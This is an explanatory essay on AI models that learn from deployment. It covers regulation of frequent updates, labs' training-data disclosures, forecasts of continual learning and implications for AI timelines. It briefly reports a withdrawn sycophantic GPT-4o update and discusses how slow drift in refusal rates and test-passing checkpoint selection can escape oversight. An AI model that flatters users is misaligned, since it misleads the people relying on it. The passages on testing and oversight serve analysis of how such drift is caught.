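The EU's AI Act is more flexible than this criticism suggests. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble stresses testing before a model first goes on the market, but it also calls for continuous assessment throughout the model's life. The Act does not specify how much testing a small update needs, and a developer on Composer's schedule would make about 1,750 such updates a year.

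The Act deals with learning after release more directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the developer specified it in advance and included it in the original one. Regulators could similarly approve a range of changes to a general-purpose model. But a developer can't specify in advance a trait that it doesn't know its training will spread.

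The American arrangement depends more on the date of release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In 30 days, Composer's schedule would produce 144 checkpoints. If each one counted as a release, officials would always be either examining an outdated model or delaying its successors. If only major versions counted, the framework would miss whatever the model learned between those versions.

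Patel proposes monthly or quarterly inspections of developers instead. Inspectors could look at how a model had changed since the last visit, what data it had learned from and how the developer screened that data. But the developer would deploy and replace about 440 checkpoints between quarterly visits. OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week, so an inspector might never have seen it in use.

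Developers also have a growing incentive to shorten their own checks. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June 2026. If models learned mainly from deployment, such a delay would give competitors' models four months of experience that Anthropic's model lacked.

Testing every checkpoint would ensure that no version goes unchecked, and Cursor already runs automatic tests on each version of Composer. But a test that compares each version only with the one before can miss slow drift. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each update lowers that rate by 0.01 percentage points. With 10,000 test prompts, chance alone moves the result by about 0.1 points, so the test couldn't distinguish any single update's decline from chance. After 1,750 updates, the refusal rate would be 81.5%. To catch this drift, the developer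 would also have to compare every checkpoint with a fixed reference.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out, because a model that passes all 10,000 tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. With ten million requests a day, that would allow 3,000 daily failures. Reusing the same tests thousands of times also creates the problem Choi describes, because a developer who keeps only the checkpoints that pass is in effect training on the tests. New, secret test questions would reduce this problem.

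Some of the most useful tests also need people, who may spend weeks looking for ways around a model's safeguards and can't start again every five hours. A developer could run automatic tests on every checkpoint and the slower tests every month, keeping the last fully tested version ready to restore. Users would still spend most of the month with a model that had passed only the automatic tests.

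## What the frontier laboratories have adopted, 2024 to 2026

Most leading AI laboratories disclose that they train on records of how people use their products, but none has announced that it deploys new weights for its main models every few hours, as Cursor does with Composer. The public evidence therefore mainly concerns periodic retraining on these records.

It is easy to read too much into this evidence. A company's data-use terms show what it may train on, which can be much more than what it actually trains on. Disclosures about a finished model show that some user data went into it, but rarely how much. Product behaviour shows even less, because an assistant that seems to know its user better each week may just be reading more saved notes about them, without any further training.

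### What the terms allow

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on users' conversations unless they turn a setting off. It had previously trained on them only if users turned the setting on, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, but applies only to conversations that users started or resumed after they accepted the terms.

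Anthropic also extended the time it keeps these conversations from 30 days to five years if the user allows training. A training cycle like Composer's uses data a few hours old, so 30 days would have been enough. Conversations with a five-year-old model would be nearly useless as on-policy data, but they could still supply realistic requests or help train systems that detect misuse, which is one of the purposes Anthropic gives. The longer period therefore suits periodic retraining better than short-cycle RL, although the terms permit both.

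Even when users turn the setting off, Anthropic lists as training sources text that they submit as feedback and text that it has flagged for breaking its usage policy.

The usual terms for business customers restrict training on their data much more tightly. Anthropic's 2025 change does not apply to its work, government and education products, or to companies that use Claude through an API. OpenAI trains on API data only if the customer opts in, according to the model profile *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). DeepSeek is an exception. It trains on API data by default, with a right to opt out, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a profile from the same site.

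These exclusions matter for Patel's argument about learning on the job, because an agent would learn details such as which client insists on paper invoices mostly from work done in business accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised not to train on data from those accounts without permission. Anthropic may train the next Claude on a freelance programmer's sessions, but normally not on a bank's.

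Since March 2026, Google has disclosed that it can use chats imported from other AI platforms to improve its services, including by training models, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which tracks changes to Google's notice. These chats could show what people liked or disliked about a competitor's answers, but they are far from on-policy data for Gemini.

### What the companies say they trained on

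The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with their AI models and other products. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, as well as 46 models for which the lab found no summary but thinks the law requires one. The companies report this information themselves, and nobody audits it.

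In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers "No" to training on interactions with the model itself and "Yes" to training on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The "No" means less than it seems to, because OpenAI collected data until 6 August and did not release the model to the public until 3 September. The ChatGPT and Codex interactions must have been with earlier models. If the most recent data included some of them, people's use of one version could have influenced its successor within about a month.

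It is unclear from either answer whether OpenAI used people's reactions or only their requests. The company trained on reactions at least once, for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. It also tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use, but this doesn't show that it trained the model on them.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) answers "Yes" to both questions for Claude Opus 5, even though the company published the summary on the day the model entered the EU market. Anthropic presumably counts use of earlier or unreleased versions, so the different answers may reflect how the two companies read the question. Anthropic's sources include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, bug reports, and chats and coding sessions that users have allowed it to use.

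Anthropic also says it may use data from its employees' work with internal-only versions of its models. This could be closer to deployment learning than anything it does with public logs. An engineer who corrects an unreleased checkpoint during real work produces fresh data from almost the same model that Anthropic is still training. Customers' privacy terms do not apply to this data, and Anthropic could collect it and retrain in short cycles without any customer seeing the process. Anthropic does not disclose how soon it uses such data or for what kind of training.

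Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, and doesn't mention user data. Anthropic had disclosed the use of user data in its EU summary for Opus 5 only weeks earlier, so the omission of user data from a system card is weak evidence that a company didn't use it.

Meta may have retrained a model on people's use of it. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta told Europeans that it would train on their questions to Meta AI. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark answers "Yes" to both questions and gives June 2026 as the latest date for the training data. That is after the model's release on 8 April, the date given in AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026).

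The simplest explanation is that Meta continued to train Muse Spark after release, in which case the data could include people's use of Muse Spark itself. According to the law firm Revera's *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for the Public Summary for AI models*, a company must revise its summary every six months and whenever further training changes the training data. Meta's summary is a second version, which fits with continued training, but Meta does not confirm this explanation. The evidence is firmer for Meta's chatbot characters, because Meta has described using predicted user reactions to choose fine-tuning examples for successive versions.

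xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) comes closest to describing constant updates. The company, which Cursor calls SpaceXAI, answers "Yes" to both questions. It gives June 2026 as the latest date for its data, then adds that the model is "continuously refined on new data" after that. It doesn't specify whether the new data comes from users, how often it changes the weights or when users get the result.

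xAI's form also shows how much such a summary can leave out. Under user data, the company describes only interactions with Grok, although Cursor has disclosed that its own logs supplied trillions of tokens. xAI may have counted these among the private datasets it obtained from unnamed partners, since SpaceX had not yet completed its purchase of Cursor.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and the models based on it. Google says it trains AI models on users' chats with its Gemini apps, with their consent where the law requires it. It does not specify how much of this data went into any particular model. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, ten months before its release, but Google says it may update the models periodically.

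There is less evidence about the Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek (2026) says that after pretraining, it trains its V4 models on question-and-answer pairs that its researchers produce, and that a small portion of these may be based on user input. If the researchers take only the questions from users, this is a borderline case, like Microsoft AI's use of Copilot logs. Tencent has gone further in one product, using its Echo method to train a code completion model on programmers' edits.

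The AI Accountability Lab lists training-data summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax but none from Alibaba or Moonshot. *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* notes that the EU disclosure rule applies to Moonshot only if the company has placed its model on the EU market. The missing summary doesn't show that Moonshot broke the law or that it avoids user data.

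### Memory, customer tuning and release dates

The memory features that users notice most do not change the model's weights. According to Transformer, Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. In April 2026, Google removed geographic limits on a similar feature, which lets Gemini use past chats for personalisation.

Anthropic's privacy measures also make it hard to give consumers separate weights. When users permit Anthropic to use their conversations, it first removes the link between each conversation and the user's ID. Anthropic can still use this data to train shared weights, but not to train a private copy for the user who supplied it.

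Google's Vertex AI platform already lets companies train LoRA adapters for Gemini, which gives each company its own separate weights. This counts as deployment learning only if a company keeps retraining its adapter on how customers respond to the agent's replies. There is no public evidence of how many companies do this.

Google researchers have also designed networks that change some of their weights during use. In Titans, a small memory module updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays the same. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a network some layers that adapt immediately and others that change slowly to preserve older knowledge.

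The Nested Learning test model had at most 1.3 billion weights. The paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the method would be enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method probably reduced forgetting only a little. The work shows that Google is studying the problem, but there is no public evidence that Gemini uses either design.

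Release dates are also ambiguous evidence of whether a laboratory trains on real-world use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The gaps of 45 and 39 days are long enough for each model to learn from people's use of the previous one, but a laboratory that trained only in simulation could release models just as quickly.

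The system cards suggest that weights stay fixed between releases. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model during training and reports most test results for the final snapshot. DeepSeek describes training and deployment as separate phases. It also publishes its weights, so downloaded copies cannot change unless their users replace or retrain them.

Some social-media users claim that laboratories quietly serve checkpoints from unfinished RL runs and learn from people's reactions. No first-hand source confirms this.

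### What laboratory staff have said

Staff at the laboratories have spoken more about whether continual learning is solvable than about what their companies do now. Transformer quotes Amodei as saying in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that the problem was easier than it looked. He later told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning. He did not describe a released Claude model whose weights are updated through use in either remark.

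Sutton and Javed, outsiders with a rival approach, see little adoption. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where they set out their big world hypothesis, Sutton complains that the weights of today's assistants never change. Javed accepts Cursor's Tab and Composer as exceptions but considers their method inefficient for a user who wants to teach a model something specific. He doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what a shared model learns.

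### Two companies founded on the proposal

Silver and Sutton have each left an employer to pursue the ideas in their essay at separate companies. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post by a reinforcement learning engineer, the company raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round, reportedly the largest ever for a European start-up. Silver says he wants to build a superintelligence that learns endlessly and discovers the foundations of all knowledge by itself.

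That goal requires learning from experience, but the experience doesn't necessarily have to come from customers. Silver's best-known programs, from AlphaGo to AlphaProof, learned in games and a proof checker, and his new company could likewise train its systems in simulation. It has not publicly shown a system or described a training method in enough detail to tell whether it will. The size of its funding round is evidence that investors take the idea seriously, but not that the company can make it work.

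Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's Keen Technologies. They want an agent to learn in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework them thoroughly.

Their method is more specific than Silver's. Javed argues that if a developer updates a whole model on a single example, the change damages what the model already knows. Cursor avoids this by averaging over many users, but an agent with one stream of experience can't. Oak Lab therefore wants every weight to have its own step size, which controls how far an update moves it:

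new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Suppose the gradient of the error is 0.5 for each of two weights, the first important for French grammar and the second for a company's database procedure. With a shared step size of 0.01, both weights move by 0.005. If the network has instead learned a step size of 0.00001 for the first and 0.1 for the second, they move by 0.000005 and 0.05, so the agent can learn the procedure while its French barely changes. This works less well if the same weight matters for both skills.

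Step sizes protect old knowledge but do not create new features. Oak Lab plans to create them with continual backpropagation, the proposed remedy for loss of plasticity. Sutton hopes the two ideas together will produce much better continual learning within a couple of years.

The energy target is further off. Sutton and Javed want to run a mind with a trillion weights on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many weights would probably take more power. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which over ten years gives

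2^(120 ÷ 18) ≈ 100

An agent would then have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts in ten years. Javed thinks the right algorithm could do even better, but neither he nor Sutton presented a working system or test results in the interview. They plan to start with a small team that already shares their approach. Sutton said only one thing about funding, that he had discussed investment with his hosts, who work for a venture capital firm.

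Javed also suggests that the large laboratories have not tried this because a new kind of algorithm would probably perform worse than existing ones at first, and companies that depend on current products can't easily accept that. This is plausible, but it would also be a convenient explanation if the method did not work.

### Where adoption stood on 5 December 2026

The table separates practices for which there is no public evidence from those that available evidence counts against.

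| Degree | Evidence that it is done | No public evidence | Evidence that it is not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notes and memory | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT | — | — |
| 2. Periodic retraining on logs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; Tencent for code completion; DeepSeek may use a little user input | Alibaba and Moonshot | Anthropic excludes business customers' sessions, and OpenAI excludes API data by default |
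| 3. Short-cycle RL | Cursor, which SpaceX has owned since August | The main models of all the laboratories, including what xAI means by continuous refinement | OpenAI's ban on internet access rules out live training of unfinished frontier models on the open web |
| 4. Separate weights | Business customers can train adapters for Gemini | Routine updates to those adapters from live use | Anthropic removes user IDs from consumer chats before training |
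| 5. A single unbroken stream | None | Unpublished research at any laboratory | Anthropic and DeepSeek describe finishing a model before they deploy it |

Periodic retraining on user data is common, but how much it improves the models is unknown. The laboratories list user data among their training sources, alongside web pages, licensed datasets and synthetic text, but don't disclose its share. None has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without user data, which would test whether agents improve mainly through deployment.

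## How soon deployment could become the main source of improvement

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel predicts that by the end of 2027 deployment will improve AI more than training before release does. No other well-known forecast gives a date for this change. Other forecasters have predicted related events, such as a solution to continual learning or an AI that learns a job as well as a person does, but either could happen while laboratories still did most of their training before release.

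### What each forecast counts as arrival

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton called the transition to the era of experience "imminent" and thought it might already have started. They judge the transition by whether experience becomes the dominant source of improvement, and practice in a proof checker counts as experience.

In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel said he would take an even bet that by 2032 AI could learn any office job as easily as a person. An AI video editor would meet that standard if, after six months, it understood his tastes and audience as well as a human editor would. He expected a broken early version long before 2032. In December 2025, he predicted that in 2026 laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

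Patel's scenario for late 2027 sets a lower standard. The model would learn from a user's approval after each week's work and gradually get better at tasks close to those it can already do. Such a model could improve mainly through deployment and still learn much less from a week's work than a person would. Patel says this might happen but gives no probability.

Anthropic's staff have been more optimistic. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), Amodei compared continual learning with reasoning, which had also looked like a fundamental obstacle until RL overcame it. In February 2026, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. He also guessed that AI would match Patel's six-month editor within one to three years, but he expects it to do so in context, which wouldn't require changing a model's weights. His colleague Sholto Douglas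 went further, predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 (quoted in Transformer).

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. He compared it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. In his view, a superintelligent AI would still have much to learn by trial and error after its release. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought it would take about a decade to fix gaps such as the lack of continual learning, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

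Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's June 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI can do most of the programming in AI research, methods that seem likely to arrive in 2032 will arrive within months.

| Forecaster | Made in | What counts as arrival | Expected | Status on 5 December 2026 |
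|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | April 2025 | Experience is the dominant source of improvement | "Imminent" | Arguably true of simulated experience, not of live use |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any office job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 | Open |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome gaps such as continual learning | About 2035 | Open |
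| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a human | 2030 to 2045 | Open |
| Patel | December 2025 | Laboratories release something they call continual learning | 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A single model learns on the job | "Good chance" by early 2028 | Open |
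| Patel | June 2026 | Deployment is the main source of improvement | End of 2027 | Open |

Both forecasts for 2026 look wrong, with less than four weeks of the year left, though Patel's was close. No leading laboratory appears to have released anything it calls continual learning, but Cursor was updating Composer from live use by March, and xAI describes Grok 4.5 as continuously refined.

Douglas set a much higher standard. The textbook author Bing Liu told Transformer that to learn at a human level, an AI would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. No public system does all of this.

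In September 2026, unsolved continual learning was still among the obstacles that Millidge, Schulman and O'Neill discussed with Patel.

Twenty months after the essay called the change "imminent", nobody has shown that a general-purpose model improves mainly through real-world experience. The prediction has no deadline, so it can't strictly fail, and it has arguably come true at Anthropic and OpenAI if measured by RL's share of computing. Silver's own company is attempting something even harder. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will have no pretraining.

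### Reasons to expect speed

Part of the necessary technology already exists. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which, by early 2027, a laboratory adds a round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real work. Kokotajlo called this a "janky" solution that better methods would soon replace. Composer's five-hour cycle was already faster in March 2026, though only in one product and with most of the training still in simulated environments. Cursor has shown that frequent updates to a very large model are possible, so a laboratory that wanted to try the same with its main model would mostly face questions of safety, data rights and reward.

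Agents have also become good enough to learn from real work. In Patel's view, each kind of training makes the next possible. Pretraining made RL workable, and RL is now producing agents that can try different strategies on an unfamiliar problem and recover from mistakes. These agents can take on projects slightly beyond their training, and if they learn from the ones that go well, they can then take on projects slightly further beyond it.

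This is plausible for tasks that resemble each other, but it applies less to skills such as winning an election, where a nearly competent agent may fail for years without finding out why.

The third reason is competition. A company that believed its rivals were about to learn from millions of sessions would have to respond, even if it was unsure how much they would gain.

### Would the leader's advantage compound?

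In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel argues that learning from deployment would widen the best model's lead. That model would attract the most users and the most complicated work, feedback from that use would improve it, and the improvement would attract more users.

Eight months earlier, he had expected no runaway winner because he thought rivals would figure out how the first version worked, copy it and improve it slightly. He also pointed out that earlier supposed advantages, such as user engagement with chatbots, had done little to reduce competition. The two positions are compatible if rivals can copy a method but can't obtain the leader's sessions.

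Diminishing returns make the outcome depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the leader has r times as many users as its rival, and the number of useful lessons grows as the number of users to the power a. Suppose also that users respond to the difference in lessons with a power b. After one round of learning, the ratio of users becomes

new ratio = r^(a × b)

so the lead grows if a × b is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. With a at 0.5, the square-root case from the earlier discussion of deployed copies, a leader with twice the users learns 1.41 times as many lessons. If b is 1, its lead in users falls from 2 to 1.41 and then to 1.19. If b is 3, because most people want whichever model is slightly better, the lead rises to 2.8 and then to 4.8. When copies mostly learn the same things and a is only 0.1, b would have to exceed 10.

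This simple model leaves out two factors: the lessons a leader has already accumulated, which would help it stay ahead, and rivals' ability to catch up by training on its outputs. But the model does show that diminishing returns alone do not refute Patel's claim, because a lead can still grow if customers switch quickly to the best model.

Patel's argument about keeping customers is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how much a shared model learns from its millionth user. At present, a programmer can start a project with one company's agent and finish it with another's. If an agent had spent months learning how a firm works, changing suppliers would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the supplier could charge more. However, several companies could have this advantage at once, each with its own customers.

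Sutskever expects something like that. He thinks companies will specialise in complicated fields such as litigation, because a rival won't want to repeat an expensive period of learning. Patel objected that one company could put a copy of its learner into every job in the economy. Sutskever accepted that the argument was valid and said only that his intuition went the other way.

Patel also expects laboratories to release their best models sooner, because they would lose feedback during a delay like Anthropic's four months with Mythos. A four-month head start matters less over time if learning slows down. For example, if lessons grow with the square root of time in use, a model that has been out for a year has learned 22% more than a rival that has been out for eight months (√(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.22). When the earlier model has been out for three years, the difference is 6%. The pressure to release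 early would be greatest just after a laboratory found a method that worked.

Developers also have a reason to delay a release. Sutskever points out that competitors learn from it that something new is possible, even if they can't see how it works.

### Results that arrive four times a year

A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. Patel's week-long sessions would allow 52 for any one user, and an agent that learned from quarterly business results would get four.

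Running more copies of the agent doesn't remove this limit. If 10,000 companies each used one, they would produce 40,000 quarterly results a year, which might be enough to average out luck. But an agent would still have to wait a quarter to learn that a new pricing plan had failed before trying a better one, so it could revise the plan only four times a year. Staggering the companies' quarters would spread the results across the year but wouldn't shorten this wait.

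The difference can be very large when each improvement builds on the last. Suppose each of Composer's updates raised some measure of skill by 0.1%, and the gains compounded for a year. The total would be

1.001^1750 ≈ 5.7

Each quarterly update would have to raise skill by about 55% to match that in four steps. Few methods keep compounding their gains for so long, so the real gap is probably smaller. But a system that updates so rarely still needs to gain far more from each result, and current methods learn little from each one.

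Developers can look for earlier signals, such as a drop in the forecast from a wholesaler's value function after a late delivery. They can also train the AI in a simulator. Both methods depend on a model of how early events lead to late ones, and developers have to check that model against real results, which still take just as long to arrive.

Silver and Sutton present this limit partly as a safety benefit. They write that the time needed to act in the physical world and observe the consequences "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Amodei similarly expects AI to make clinical trials much faster, but "not infinitely fast".

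This constraint applies only to improvements that need physical experience. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that progress could be especially rapid when AI improves its own network designs, training methods and data, because manufacturing doesn't limit that work. An AI might therefore become much better at programming and mathematics in a year in which it learned little about running a factory.

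### Customers and the cost of separate weights

Business customers could delay the shift further, since the laboratories' usual terms exclude their sessions from training. Patel expects these customers to be wary of deployment learning because they will see that it locks them in. He also expects laboratories to use discounts and restrictions, which may persuade many of them to agree, but a bank that faces legal penalties for exposing a client's data may still refuse.

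Separate weights would ease the fear of leaks between customers, but they are expensive to run. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than calculating with them. Suppose a chip could do 300 calculations in the time it takes to read one weight. It would waste almost all of its capacity if it generated only one answer at a time, because it would use each weight just once per read, whereas generating many answers together would let it use the same read for all of them.

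A model that used every weight for every token would need 300 simultaneous answers to keep the chip busy. DeepSeek V3 uses only some of its weights for any one token, so a given weight serves only some of the answers. If that share were one in eight, the number needed would be

300 × 8 = 2,400

which is Patel's rough minimum. The model actually uses about one weight in 18, which would raise the number to 5,400. For a single user with a private copy, the chip would do one calculation where it could have done 300, and this is why Patel puts the penalty at more than a hundredfold.

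Suppose an agent writes five million tokens a day and a shared model costs $1 per million. The agent would cost $5 a day on shared weights and $500 a day on its own weights. A firm could avoid most of the extra cost if 1,200 employees each kept two agents writing at the same time, but a dentist's office would have too few agents to do this.

Adapters can avoid the cost of separate weights for each customer, since a server can run many adapters on one frozen model. Patel applies his estimate only to knowledge that won't fit in them. Transformer compares an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. The cost of separate weights will matter little if most of what an agent learns on the job is small changes, such as how a firm formats its invoices, but much more if each customer's agent has to acquire whole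 new skills.

The cost doesn't stop a developer from updating one shared model for everyone. Patel reports Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could do different jobs while a central model periodically learns from all of them.

### Three cases for AI timelines

Many people follow this debate because of what it implies for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. In his June 2025 post, Patel treats the lack of continual learning as a reason to expect a delay. The length of any delay depends on whether AI needs to learn from deployment to have such effects, and on how far away that kind of learning is.

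If AI needs to learn from deployment and a method for doing so is near, the change could be abrupt, because copies of a model might be able to merge what they have learned, which people can't do. Patel argues that a model that learned every job at once could in effect become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, whereas the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or some 3,300 times as many. If AI learned as much as people do from the same experience and computing, existing hardware would already be enough for a vastly superhuman system. He infers that efficient learning will probably require much more computing in AI than in people, which would slow the change.

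Even then, some fields would change sooner than others. An agent that gets feedback within the hour would improve long before one that waits for a drug trial. If Patel's dates are right, programming and customer service might change greatly before 2030, and medicine and company management some years later.

If deployment learning is needed but far away, models would keep getting better at tasks that software can check, but they wouldn't take over whole jobs. Patel expected in December 2025 that by 2030 the laboratories would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year and still not have automated all office work. A delay beyond 2030 could also make further delay more likely. He notes that the computing used to train the leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years, and that chips, power and money can't support this growth much past the end of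 the decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from new ideas, and a breakthrough in any given year would become less likely.

The lack of continual learning is a good reason to expect a long wait only if deployment learning is both needed and far away. Someone who gives a 60% chance that it is needed, and a 50% chance that it is far away if needed, should give only a 30% chance that both are true.

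AI could also invent the missing method itself, as Kokotajlo expects. In December 2025, Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had struggled with for most of a century. His objection was weakened in 2026, when Claude helped settle mathematical questions that had been open even longer, without any reported learning on the job. But research on learning is messier than mathematics, because a proof checker can't confirm that a training method will work at scale.

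Deployment learning may not be needed at all. On the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei asked listeners to imagine ten million Nobel prize winners who could never absorb a new textbook. He said they would be limited but would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He told Patel that pretraining, RL and long contexts could produce trillions of dollars of revenue on their own. According to Chiang, OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

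In this case, forecasts of continual learning are of little use for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Developers could even leave continual learning out. Amodei suggested in February 2026 that this might make AI safer, though he doubted that countries would keep an agreement to do so.

The case depends on how far skills learned in training carry over to work that nobody simulated, and on whether better AI speeds up AI research as a whole. Amodei estimated in early 2026 that coding models made Anthropic's work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months before. Schulman told Patel that September that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times as productive, because whatever the model still does badly then limits the pace of the work.
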